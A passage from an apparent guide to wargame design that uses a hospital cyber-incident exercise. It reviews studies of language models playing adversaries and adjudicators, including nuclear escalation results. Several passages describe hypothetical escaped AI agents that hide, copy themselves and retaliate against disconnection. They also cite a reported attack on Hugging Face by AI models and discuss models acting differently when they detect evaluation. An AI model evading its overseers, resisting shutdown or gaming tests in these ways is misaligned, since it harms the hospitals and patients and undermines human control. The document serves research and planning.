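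Knowledge, permitted effects, limits and the scripted first turn are the same on all three cards. The evidence also fits all three, because the gang built the agents in every version and the agents can faintly resemble its earlier work.

Separate cards are worth writing only if they lead to different behaviour. The designers can check this by asking what each adversary would do if the hospitals disconnected. Under the ransom card, the gang might threaten to publish patients' names. The waiting-list agents would resume their task when the hospitals reconnected, and the survival agents might stay hidden long after that.

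A conclusion that holds under every adversary card is useful even before anyone has identified the intruder. Suppose groups lose hours arguing over who may order a disconnection, whichever of the three adversaries they face. The ministry can then settle that point in its agreement with suppliers. Negotiation, by contrast, might help only under the ransom card, so the agreement should require evidence that a person is in charge of the attack before anyone negotiates.

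However, the cards are not a sample of real intruders, so a result that appears under two of the three cards doesn't have a two-in-three chance of being right. A single design team may also leave the same possibility out of every card, so it helps to have an outsider write one of them.

If the ministry can afford only eight runs, it should give every group the same briefing and use each card two or three times. It could save money by using one card and asking the adversary player afterwards what they would have done with the others, but the students in *Role Thinking* did little better than guessing on much the same kind of question.

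## How well language models simulate an adversary

The ministry could give the role cards to a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, instead of recruiting people to play the adversary. The model would read its card and the news of each turn, then reply with the agents' next two effects. Unlike a person, it could also face the same situation 200 times before the first run, so the designers could see how its choices vary.

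The ministry might claim any of three things for such a model, and each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | In the hospital game | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model imitates a human opponent | It plays the ransom card as a real gang would | People with the same card, or real gangs, make similar choices |
| The model predicts what an AI system would do | It plays the survival card as escaped agents would | AI agents with similar access and working tools behave the same way in a contained test |
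| The model supplies useful moves | It thinks of something that makes the players argue | Players and experts find the moves possible and worth discussing |

A move the model invents can be useful even if no real intruder would make it. For example, if the model has the agents restore every correct booking just before the vote, the players must decide whether they still want to disconnect, and the ministry can learn from their debate.

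The other two claims are much harder to support. A chatbot describing what escaped agents would do is not in their position, so being an AI doesn't mean it can predict them. It has no access to anything, it is following different instructions, and it may not be the model that the agents run on.

### Comparisons with other models and with people

The first large studies had models play world leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) compared five models. In each simulation, one model ran eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few simulations ended in nuclear use. No people played the same game, so the study couldn't show whether human leaders would have escalated less.

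Some of that escalation may have come from the prompt. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran one of the scenarios with a single small model, ten times for each variation. When they added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted, the average escalation score fell by 57 per cent. It fell by 48 per cent when they instead lowered the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Elbaum and Panter regard this as good news for governments that want to use such models. But the results also make it harder to know how hostile a simulated adversary would be, because one added instruction can more than halve the escalation score.

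*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. The researchers had 214 experts play in 48 teams, then used three OpenAI models to simulate teams in the same game, with 80 simulated games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. These counts overstate the resemblance because the researchers treated an action as matching whenever they found no statistically significant difference, and with 48 human teams they would have missed many moderate differences.

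The models were also bad at playing distinct characters. Whether the simulated players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, and their discussions were unnaturally harmonious. A model with this weakness might play the ransom gang and the waiting-list agents in much the same way, which would make it pointless to write separate cards for them.

All these models are now badly out of date, so we can infer little about current models from their scores. Models should still be compared with people, but none of the three 2026 studies described next included that comparison.

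### Nuclear crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns across seven scenarios. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an action, and then privately chose one from a list of 30 that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The chosen action could differ from the announced one.

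Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Elsewhere he gives 95 per cent as the share in which both sides made nuclear signals, and says that actual use was less common. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because it held back, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight.

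The rules explain much of this. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore nearly always have lost territory, so the absence of concessions was nearly built into the game. The scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, the players were told that they would lose their allies if they backed down, and in another that survival required "decisive nuclear action".

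To simulate accidents, the simulation also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing any nuclear-level action a model chose with a more extreme one, never a milder one. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 such accidents and objects that Payne's totals mix them with the models' own choices. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Payne reports that accidents caused two of them, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and that Gemini chose all-out war in the third.

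Different models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules can't explain the difference. In a scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini threatened cities with nuclear weapons within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. This is the study's best evidence that the models have tendencies of their own, although it comes from one game per pairing.

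The effect of deadlines is harder to interpret. Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, including the one that demanded nuclear action, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Playing each scenario both with and without a deadline would separate them. He could also find out how much the territory rule contributed by running the games again under a rule that doesn't reward escalation. Having people play under the original rules would show whether the models were unusually aggressive or had just worked out how to win.

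In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute the escalation to the models' training data. The published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and has far less on how to de-escalate or accept defeat. States also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, since deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private, where they can't become training data. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie don't test it.

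League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the game's objectives instead. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the first version, the states held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one of the states, Red, had extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the states avoided both war and demonstrations. In the third, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

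League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that this is little more than a hypothesis. Their first two versions also differed from Payne's games in that the players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list. They don't know which of these differences mattered. They propose varying both while keeping the model and scenario fixed, which would take a few hundred runs. This is the same two-by-two design as the ministry's four briefings, but much easier to run because it doesn't require finding 240 players.

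### An AI playing Russia

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a single five-turn game in which a model that its report calls ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. Some of the allies wanted to press on and others urged restraint.

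This is decent evidence that the model supplied useful moves. It is weaker evidence that the model played Russia realistically, because the attachés and four outside specialists on Russia knew they were assessing an AI, and no human team played the same role for comparison. They recognised the mixture of legal argument, deniable action and economic pressure, but several found the AI too rational because it never made a nuclear threat or reacted out of proportion, which they thought Russian leaders might do.

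Wolfe suggests two reasons for the models' caution. The prompt included a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Models also learn from a broad range of texts and may default to measured, consensus-style answers. Replaying the game without the penalty would help separate the two explanations. Giving a human team the same instructions, including the penalty, could show whether people would have been just as careful.

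The AI also got facts wrong. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland, and cited a maritime safety convention as the basis for a kind of zone that the convention doesn't provide for. A gamemaster checked its moves only lightly for obvious errors.

Set side by side, these games show the models mostly doing what the design encouraged.

| Game | What the design encouraged | What the models did |
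|---|---|---|
| Payne | Escalating further than the opponent, which won territory | Used tactical nuclear weapons in most games |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | Nothing in particular, since players set their own goals | Avoided war |
| League and Dawson, third version | Settling the dispute on Red's terms | Used nuclear weapons |
| Wolfe | Avoiding escalation, which the prompt penalised | Kept the pressure below open conflict |
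| Elbaum and Panter | Thinking about de-escalation | Escalated less than half as much as before |

The games used different models and scenarios, so the pattern doesn't prove that design matters more than the model. But it does mean that before reporting an AI adversary's aggression or caution, a designer should change the instructions and check whether the behaviour persists. If a model playing the ransom card threatens to publish patients' names, the ministry learns that the threat fits the card, but learns very little about how often real gangs make such threats.

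### Asking a model to play a rogue AI

League and Dawson also ran Napoleonic wargames, in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They think the AI was reciting history instead of reasoning about its position.

Something similar could easily happen with the survival card. A language model learns to continue a text the way the texts it was trained on continue. Nearly everything written about France in 1812 goes on to the invasion. Much of what people have written about AI systems that escape their makers is fiction, in which the AI usually hides, copies itself and turns on people, because an AI that keeps moving 50 patients up a waiting list makes a less dramatic story. A designer who opens the prompt with "You are a rogue AI" may therefore get the behavior of a fictional AI. This effect is inferred from how the models work and from the Napoleonic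 games, and its size in a game like the hospital one is unknown.

The designers can test whether the player's label changes how the model behaves by writing the waiting-list card twice. One version calls the player a rogue AI, and the other calls it a scheduling program that keeps moving certain patients up the lists. Both versions give the player the same aim, knowledge and limits. If the model sends staff threatening messages only under the first version, the label caused the threats.

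A second problem arises when a model can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that the model may then behave better because somebody is watching, or worse because nothing it does in a simulation has consequences.

Models seem able to tell when they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models as they read prompts, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use. For all six, a simple classifier using only this activity could separate the two kinds. Given one prompt of each kind, it would pick out the evaluation prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that the models register the difference, but not that they act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who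 found that models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. The threat to validity is therefore real, but nobody can yet say how large it is for a given model.

Wargame designers usually tell the model in the prompt that it is playing a game, so it doesn't have to detect this. That matters little if the model is standing in for a gang, since human players also know they are playing. It matters much more if the designers claim that the model predicts what an AI system would do, because agents inside a real supplier's network would be changing real bookings, and a model may treat those differently from bookings on a role card. To support that claim, specialists would have to observe agents in a contained technical test that resembles a real job and compare the results with the role-play, though the agents might recognise that as a test too.

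### The case against AI players, and the reply

Panda and Reddie call wargames played entirely by models a category error. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement under pressure, including how people reason and argue before making a decision, and say a game between models yields data about models. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that a model has no grudge against the facilitator, doesn't forget things as people do, and treats the game as a task with a best answer. She also cites the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face and asks why anyone would expect such systems to follow a game's rules. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames that rely on language models should not inform policy without an auditable safety case.

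League and Dawson reply that models should be compared with human players, not held to a standard of perfection. Human players bring moods, backgrounds and a bias towards action that no experiment can fully control, whereas designers can change a model's instructions and run it again. League and Dawson also expect people and AI systems to make more and more decisions together. If that happens, how models decide would be worth studying in wargames for its own sake.

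Green's role-players had no salary or river water at stake either, yet they forecast decisions more accurately than the game theorists, which weakens the sceptics' point about human stakes. Green could check the forecasts against real decisions, but the studies of AI players have no such decisions for comparison. Researchers could test models the same way by having them act out disputes that ended after their training did, so that the outcomes weren't in the training data. Until a model is shown to do well on such a test, the ministry has no good reason to treat its simulated ransom gang's moves as a forecast.

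The objection that such games produce only data about models is much weaker for the survival card, because the adversary would be a model. But the ministry would want data on how models act, which a role-play doesn't provide because the models only write about acting.

No one in this dispute objects much to using models for ideas. Panda and Reddie would readily let them draft injects or help a human team think through an adversary's likely responses. In the hospital game, a model could propose five moves each turn, and a human adversary player could pick two or ignore them all.

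### Checks before the first run

If the designers want the model to choose the moves, they should test it before any players arrive. They can start by giving it the same moment many times, such as the announcement that the hospitals will disconnect in an hour, and recording the model's exact version and settings. If the gang never threatens to publish names in 20 tries, the true rate of threats could still be as high as 14 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if it makes no threats in 100 tries.

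Repeating a simulation shows how much the model's output varies, but not whether it is right. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

The next step is to reword the card without changing its meaning. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) does this systematically, shuffling the order of the possible answers and adding framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. It also cites Touchent's finding that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English. In the hospital game, the designers could write five versions of each card. If the model's choices differ more between two versions of the ransom card than between the ransom card and the survival card, the wording is affecting its choices more than the adversary's aims are.

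A second model, preferably from another company, should then play the same cards. If only one model threatens to publish names, the threat depends on the choice of model. If both do, the threat may come from the card or from texts that both models were trained on, so their agreement doesn't show that the threat is realistic.

Comparing the model with people takes more work, but the study can be much smaller than the one by Lamparth and colleagues, which recruited 48 teams. Ten people who have dealt with extortion gangs, such as police negotiators, could each read the ransom card and say what they would do when the disconnection is announced. The designers should compare the full range of answers, because a model that always picks the most common human answer doesn't reproduce the disagreement among people.

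Finally, experts should review the moves without knowing who made them. The role card's fixed format for moves already hides most differences in style. An editor can even out the length and remove other clues to the source, such as response time. The experts then mark each move as impossible, possible or likely, and guess whether a person or a model wrote it. If people and models wrote equal numbers of moves and the experts guess right much more than half the time, the review wasn't blind. The designers then need to find out what gave the model away before they show the moves to new experts.

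## Deciding what the players' actions achieve

The adversary player decides what the gang attempts, but someone else has to decide whether those attempts and the players' own actions work. Suppose that at noon a group orders the supplier to disconnect all 40 hospitals within 12 hours, and wants each hospital to have a checked theatre list for the next morning. According to the state sheet, the supplier can cut the connections in ten minutes, so only the lists are uncertain. The agents have been altering bookings for days, so staff at each hospital have to check them against the medical records, which the agents can't change.

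In *rigid adjudication*, fixed rules determine what each action achieves. For example, the designers might set a rule that one clerk at each hospital checks two bookings an hour. According to the state sheet, each hospital plans 30 operations a day and can do 60 per cent of them on paper, so it needs 18 checked bookings. If the players give the order at noon, each clerk can check 24 by midnight, and the order succeeds. Every group that gives this order at that time gets the same answer within seconds. Rigid rules can also include chance, such as a die roll for each hospital.

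The hospital director then points out that the clerks go home at six, which the rule ignores. In *semi-rigid adjudication*, the adjudicator starts from the rule but may overrule it. In six hours a clerk checks only 12 bookings, so each hospital is six short, or 240 across all 40 hospitals. If the supplier offers to pay for overtime, the adjudicator can change the ruling again. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023) recommends a "deliberative" version, in which the control team shows players the rule's result and they discuss it before anyone settles the outcome. The handbook covers games in which players try to change people's attitudes and behaviour, for which reliable tables are also scarce.

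In *free adjudication*, an adjudicator or panel decides by judgement alone. They might rule that 34 hospitals manage and six small ones cancel the morning's operations. This method works well for ideas that nobody foresaw, such as asking surgeons to phone their own patients. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, warns that it takes the referees a lot of time and is open to their biases, whereas the UK Ministry of Defence calls it relatively rapid. Both can be right about speed, because one adjudicator can rule in a minute, while a panel that consults three specialists takes longer.

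In a *matrix game*, a format invented by Chris Engle, the players argue about whether an action succeeds. A manager might give three reasons why the order should succeed: the connections take ten minutes to cut, the medical records are sound, and the hospitals have all afternoon. An opponent replies that the clerks leave at six and nobody has warned the night staff. The referee then sets a probability and rolls dice. Because the players explain their reasoning aloud, a notetaker can record it. But the arguments take up everyone's time, usually limit each team to one action a turn, and give a fluent manager better odds than a less fluent one with the same plan.

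| Method | Time | Consistency between groups | Room for surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Seconds, after long preparation | High, even if the rule is wrong | Little, since the rules cover only what the designers foresaw |
| Semi-rigid | Longer, since staff apply the rule and then discuss it | Good if later groups get the same exceptions | Moderate |
| Free | A minute for one person, much longer for a panel | Low unless someone records each ruling | High |
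| Matrix game | Several minutes of everyone's time | Low, since the arguments differ | High |

### What the players hear

Turnitsa calls adjudication *open* when the participants talk through the outcome together, as they do in a matrix game. In *closed adjudication*, the control team decides in private and tells each player only what they could find out. The UK Ministry of Defence prefers transparency unless something else matters more, because people can then check how the control team reached its rulings.

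The hospital game needs some secrecy. If the control team debated in front of everyone whether disconnection had removed the agents, the managers would learn things real managers wouldn't know. The adversary player also isn't allowed to hear what the players say in private, so in a matrix game a member of the control team should argue against the plan in the adversary player's place. The designers could adjudicate the theatre lists openly and decide in private what happens to the agents.

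The control team should explain results to players even when adjudication is closed. In an essay appended to *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), Rubel describes umpires who tell a commander what share of his force he has lost but not why, sometimes because they lack the time and sometimes because they don't know. He objects that the commander then makes his next decision without information that the game has withheld, which differs from the uncertainty of a real war. Telling the hospital director only that "the lists weren't ready" would cause the same problem. She could find out with one phone call that her clerk had checked 12 bookings and gone home, so the control team should tell her that.

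### Turning opinions into odds

Often there isn't enough data to write a rule. *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, by Mouat, who commands a British military wargaming school, classes cyber operations as "unmeasurable", along with politics and morale. The methods it lists include asking a crowd to estimate the odds and rolling percentile dice, which produce a number from 1 to 100, to apply them.

In the hospital game, the control team could ask two theatre managers, an engineer, a security specialist and an emergency planner how likely the noon order is to succeed. Each writes down a percentage before hearing the others. If the answers are 30, 40, 60, 60 and 80, the median, or middle value, is 60, so the order succeeds on a roll of 60 or less. The highest and lowest estimates are 50 points apart.

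The mean would be 54, but one extreme answer can shift it a long way. If the lowest estimate had been zero, the mean would have fallen to 48, while the median would still be 60. Asking for numbers also avoids confusion over what words mean. Mouat notes that no adjective makes most people think of a 30 per cent chance.

The spread of the estimates is itself a result, and the ministry should keep it. The order would succeed on rolls up to 30 with the lowest estimate and up to 80 with the highest, so on half of all rolls, those from 31 to 80, the outcome depends on whose estimate the control team uses. Five estimates ranging from 55 to 65 could have the same median, but the choice of expert would then affect the outcome on only ten rolls in a hundred.

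The control team should ask whoever gave the highest and lowest estimates to explain them. Perhaps the engineer, who wrote 80, was thinking only about cutting the connections, while the theatre manager, who wrote 30, also took into account when the clerks go home. If the engineer then changes 80 to 50, the median drops to 50 and the spread to 30. The control team should keep both sets of answers. The spread fell by 20 points because the engineer had misunderstood the question, but the remaining 30 reflect a disagreement about hospitals, which the ministry might settle by holding a drill at two or three of them.

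A narrow spread doesn't prove that the experts are right, because all five may share the same mistake. The spread also tends to widen as more people answer, so designers should compare it only between panels of the same size.

Dice make it harder for the ministry to compare groups. If two groups give the noon order and the control team rolls separately for each, with a 60 per cent chance of success, there is a 48 per cent chance that one succeeds and the other fails. Their second turns would then differ because of luck. The control team can avoid this by rolling once, before the first run, and using that number for every group that gives the same order.

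### The adjudicator as a player

The odds are still opinions, however carefully the control team combines them. Downes-Martin (2011) argues in *Adjudication* that this is why adjudication breaks down on new problems. In a conventional battle, by contrast, the adjudicator can use physics and the records of past fighting to establish what could happen, and then only has to pick one of the possible outcomes, by rolling dice or by choosing the one that best serves the sponsor's question.

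Downes-Martin's example of a new problem is information warfare during a regional nuclear conflict, which nobody has ever fought. The adjudicators must decide what could happen, what did happen and how much of it the players learn. To steer the game towards the sponsor's question, they must also guess what the players will do next. Yet they understand the problem no better than the players do. Downes-Martin asks why the adjudicators' expert advisers aren't playing instead, if they know more. He concludes that the adjudicators are the dominant players, although everyone treats them as neutral controllers. He adds that sponsors tend to choose senior people as adjudicators, and that these people's past success makes them overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

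Downes-Martin also objects that games record what players decided instead of why. He cites research that people can't reliably say what they would have done with different information, and infers that decisions in a game are a poor guide to decisions in a real crisis. Beliefs are more durable, since people tend to keep them even when the evidence is against them. He therefore wants analysts to record the reasons for each decision, the message a player meant to send and the message the other side received. He wants the same information from the adjudicators. A nuclear wargame at the US Naval War College in 2009 collected it from the players but not the adjudicators.

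Downes-Martin goes too far in dismissing decisions. Green's role-players reached the real decision more often than not, so we can learn something from decisions made in character. Downes-Martin also only hypothesizes that beliefs carry over into real life, and admits that what people say about their own beliefs is unreliable.

Players' reasons are still worth recording because they help show whether a decision depended on a ruling. Suppose a manager delays a public statement. If she did so because the control team had told her that no journalist knew about the incident, a different ruling might have changed her mind, but it probably wouldn't have if she was afraid of her board.

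Downes-Martin's point about adjudicators is harder to answer, and AI incidents are a good test of it. In a 2013 article of the same title, he limits the argument to games that explore poorly understood problems, not games that teach officers about familiar ones. A game about AI agents in a hospital supplier involves both kinds of problem. Hospitals have lost the use of their computers before, to criminals and to ordinary faults, so the control team can find out how staff coped with paper records. An engineer can estimate how long reconnection takes. But there are no comparable records of what escaped agents do when 40 hospitals disconnect at once. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models in July 2026 is a real case, but one case can't show how often agents would hide, retaliate or give up. An adjudicator who rules on the agents' response therefore has to make up part of what happens.

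Starting the game after the intrusion avoids one such ruling. Ed McGrady, who headed CNA's wargaming group for many years, recommends this approach in INFORMS's *Wargaming Cybersecurity* (2018). But the players' responses also have technical effects, so somebody still has to decide whether disconnection removes the agents.

If the adjudicator rules that the agents retaliate by scrambling every list they can still reach, the managers may hesitate to disconnect anything again. The ministry could report that managers became cautious after retaliation, but not that disconnection provokes retaliation, because the adjudicator invented that response.

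### How adjudication goes wrong

Adjudicators sometimes make a decision that belonged to the players. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, searched the archives of Cold War wargames and found that American policymakers were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons in them. In one of the few games where players did use them, the team playing the Soviet Union had submitted an order for a pre-emptive strike as a contingency. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team never got the chance to give the order. A participant at the forum suggested that the strike may have resulted from the way the game worked, and that the control team should have asked whether the players still wanted it. Drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. If the hospital players write "disconnect if the agents reach the medical records", the control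 team should ask whether they still want to disconnect once the agents get there.

Skipping time creates a similar problem. The second turn of the hospital game starts two days after the first, and real managers would make dozens of decisions in that time. If the control team assumes that the managers said nothing to the press, it has answered one of the ministry's questions on the players' behalf. Rubel says that military games almost always jump ahead to finish on schedule, and that their reports rarely, if ever, mention the distortion. He would rather stop some games early and continue them in a later game. An easier, partial remedy is to ask the players for instructions before the jump, including who may speak to journalists and what would make them reconnect early.

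*Wargame Pathologies* also warns about undocumented "hand waving", in which controllers allow something unrealistic or forbid something realistic. For example, a tired adjudicator might agree that the hospitals can borrow clerks from each other without asking whether any are free. Rubel accepts that such assumptions are sometimes necessary, especially in games about future technology. But if nobody writes them down, the analysts can't tell which results depend on them.

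Fixed rules can also hide mistakes. Rubel recalls a student wargame that used a RAND computer simulation to decide the outcomes. The students commanding the air forces kept complaining about their results. After a long search, the staff found that the program treated tactical aircraft as only 25 per cent effective at night. That rule dated from before aircraft had infrared imaging and night-vision goggles, and nobody had changed it during years of updates to the rest of the program. A rule about what AI agents can do would go out of date much faster. The staff found the error only because players objected, which is a good reason to take the hospital game's objection slips seriously.

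### Logs, confidence and challenge

Rubel's cure for hand-waving is for the game director to make umpires keep track of their major assumptions. The UK Ministry of Defence also wants the control team to record the reasons for its rulings and to state what it doesn't know. An entry for the noon order might look like this:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ruling | All 40 hospitals disconnect on time, but each has checked only 12 of the 18 bookings it needs |
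| Method | Fixed rule, overruled by the adjudicator |
| Reason | The clerks go home at six |
| Assumption | No hospital pays overtime unless the players arrange it |
| Not known | Whether night staff could check bookings |
| Confidence | Moderate. Two theatre managers agree, but nobody has timed the work |
| Later groups | Same ruling, unless their order covers overtime |

The confidence entry is separate from the odds. According to *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* (2025), British intelligence analysts also use one scale for how likely something is and another for their confidence in that judgement. The lists being ready and the agents going quiet might each be given a 60 per cent chance, but the first estimate deserves high confidence if it comes from records of many similar outages, while the second is little more than a guess. If Downes-Martin is right about overconfidence,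 the adjudicator shouldn't be the only person who fills in this entry.

Another remedy is rotation, in which players and adjudicators swap places between games. A theatre manager who played last week may notice that this week's adjudicator expects too much of the clerks. In the hospital game, a player can become an adjudicator but can't then go back to playing a manager, because adjudicators know that a gang set the agents running. Rotation also makes comparisons harder. If one adjudicator handles all the runs with strong evidence and another handles all those with weak evidence, the ministry can't separate the effect of the evidence from that of the adjudicator. Each adjudicator should therefore handle every version equally often.

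The UK Ministry of Defence also recommends "red teaming" the adjudication. This red team challenges the control team's assumptions and rulings rather than playing the enemy. In a small game, one outsider could read the log between turns and ask what evidence supports each entry. For the most important rulings, the control team can use two methods and compare the results, which is also a first step towards measuring how much adjudicators disagree.

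All this takes time, and there is little evidence on how much it improves rulings. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that no approach to wargaming influence has been definitively proven. The log is still worth keeping, because without one nobody could check the rulings afterwards.

### Choosing a method

Designers don't need to use one method for the whole game. They can go through the actions that players are likely to take and ask the following questions about each:

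1. Does any later decision depend on the outcome? If not, adjudicate nothing. The UK Ministry of Defence agrees that not every action needs a ruling.
2. Does the state sheet already give the answer? If so, read it out.
3. Are there records or measurements from similar events? If so, write a rule before the first run. Let the adjudicator overrule it when players do something unforeseen, and apply the same exception to every later group.
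4. If there are no records, do some people have relevant experience? If so, collect private estimates and roll dice. Use a matrix game instead if the players' arguments are worth the extra time.
5. Does nobody have relevant experience? Then choose an outcome in advance, give it to every group and report it as a starting condition. If the outcome matters a great deal, use a different one in half the runs.

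For the noon order, the control team would read the ten minutes from the state sheet and use a rule, with exceptions, for the theatre lists. It could ask five people for the odds that the newspapers find out by morning. The designers should decide before anyone plays whether the agents survive disconnection, because that falls under the last question. The adversary player would still choose what any surviving agents try next.

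If nobody adjudicates the players' actions, the players never face the results of their own advice, as happened in RAND's exercises with a prewritten second turn. A game meant to train managers or test a plan can rarely skip adjudication. But if the ministry only wants to compare who orders the disconnection and what evidence they ask for first, it can end each run at the vote without adjudicating what follows.

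## Measuring how much the adjudicator decides

When the hospital game continues past the vote, the ministry's conclusions depend partly on rulings about theatre lists, newspapers and agents. Another adjudicator might have ruled differently, and the ministry can't tell how often from the log of a single game. Asking the same person to rule again is of limited use, because people remember what they decided. An AI adjudicator can rule on the same action twice without remembering its first ruling.

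In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much rulings vary by taking 378 actions from an exercise, keeping every die roll the same and changing only the adjudicator.

### The exercise

The exercise comes from the Long Game Project, a wargaming consultancy in Melbourne that Epstein founded. Like the hospital game, it starts after the intrusion. It concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and what investigators could prove afterwards. The seven roles are the lab behind the agents, the platform they attacked, competing labs, a regulator, investigators, sceptics and the agents' successors. The game lasts six turns, each representing a month.

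The designers varied what the characters accept as proof of the agents' intentions. Under one standard, the agents' reasoning traces (the text a model writes while it works through a task) are enough. Under another, only the agents' behaviour counts. Under the third, traces count if a second source backs them up. Epstein used nine games, three under each standard, with 42 actions in each. A fixed script supplied every role's actions.

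The Long Game Project published four findings, each about an event that might or might not happen in a game:

- The lab lets outside investigators examine a phase of the incident that it had kept in-house.
- A condition on releasing future agents wins adoption.
- The investigators admit a weakness in their evidence that the sceptics share, which is that reasoning traces may not show why an AI acted.
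- The next generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work.

The moves in the nine games were scripted, so the number of times the lab opened up depends on the script, the rules and the dice, and is very weak evidence about real labs. But the script makes the games a good test of adjudicators, because no player can react to a ruling and distort the comparison between them.

### From stated odds to a die roll

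Each action in the script comes with the player's own estimate of its chance of success and a list of pros and cons. The published exercise used a fixed rule to turn an estimate of *p* per cent into a target on a 20-sided die:

$$\text{target} = \text{round}\left(\frac{100-p}{5}\right)+1$$

An estimate of 60 per cent gives a target of 9. Twelve of the die's 20 faces show 9 or more, so the chance of success is still 60 per cent. Each pro then adds a point to the roll and each con subtracts one, up to three points either way, with a further adjustment for the player's resources.

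In Epstein's example, a player claims a 60 per cent chance of success and the die shows 10. The rule adds 2 to the roll, and the total of 12 beats the target of 9, so the action succeeds. Epstein then gave the same action and roll to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and let it set its own target. Gemini set a target of 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the action failed.

The action succeeds on a roll of 7 or more under the published rule and 12 or more under Gemini's ruling, so the outcome differs only on rolls from 7 to 11. A roll of 15 succeeds under both, even though the chance of success is 70 per cent under the rule and 45 per cent under Gemini's ruling. Counting changed outcomes therefore captures the differences players would have noticed, but understates how far two adjudicators' opinions differ.

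### Ruling twice on the same action

Epstein gave the 378 actions to Gemini and to Anthropic's Opus 5 under two of the methods described earlier. The model had the same information in both versions, but it started from the rule's target in the semi-rigid one, while in the free one it set its own target and treated the player's odds as one more claim. Epstein then ran each model again.

| Comparison | Outcomes changed, semi-rigid | Outcomes changed, free |
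|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 against itself | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro against itself | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 against Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Epstein points out that an adjudicator that starts from a rule was always likely to vary less than one that starts without one. The new finding is the size of the difference. With free adjudication, each model contradicted itself on about one action in seven.

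In the semi-rigid version, Gemini kept the rule's number on 93 per cent of rulings and Opus on only 16 per cent, yet Opus was more consistent, so the models weren't simply copying the number.

To interpret the last row, suppose that Opus and Gemini had exactly the same opinions. They would still disagree about as often as each disagrees with itself, which is 4.4 per cent of the time under semi-rigid adjudication and 14.7 per cent under free adjudication. The remaining disagreement, about 3 percentage points under either method, comes from using a different model, though nine games are too few to be sure that this difference is real. For a control team, setting rules for adjudication probably matters more than choosing between two companies' models.

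### Forty changes and a steady pass rate

Epstein also assembled a panel of four models from different companies: Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6. Each gave a ruling without seeing the others', and the median chance of success set the target.

The panel reversed the published rule's result for 40 of the 378 actions, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Most of these changes cancelled out in the total, so 271 actions (72 per cent) succeeded under the rule and 279 (74 per cent) under the panel. A comparison of the pass rates alone would therefore make the two methods look nearly interchangeable.

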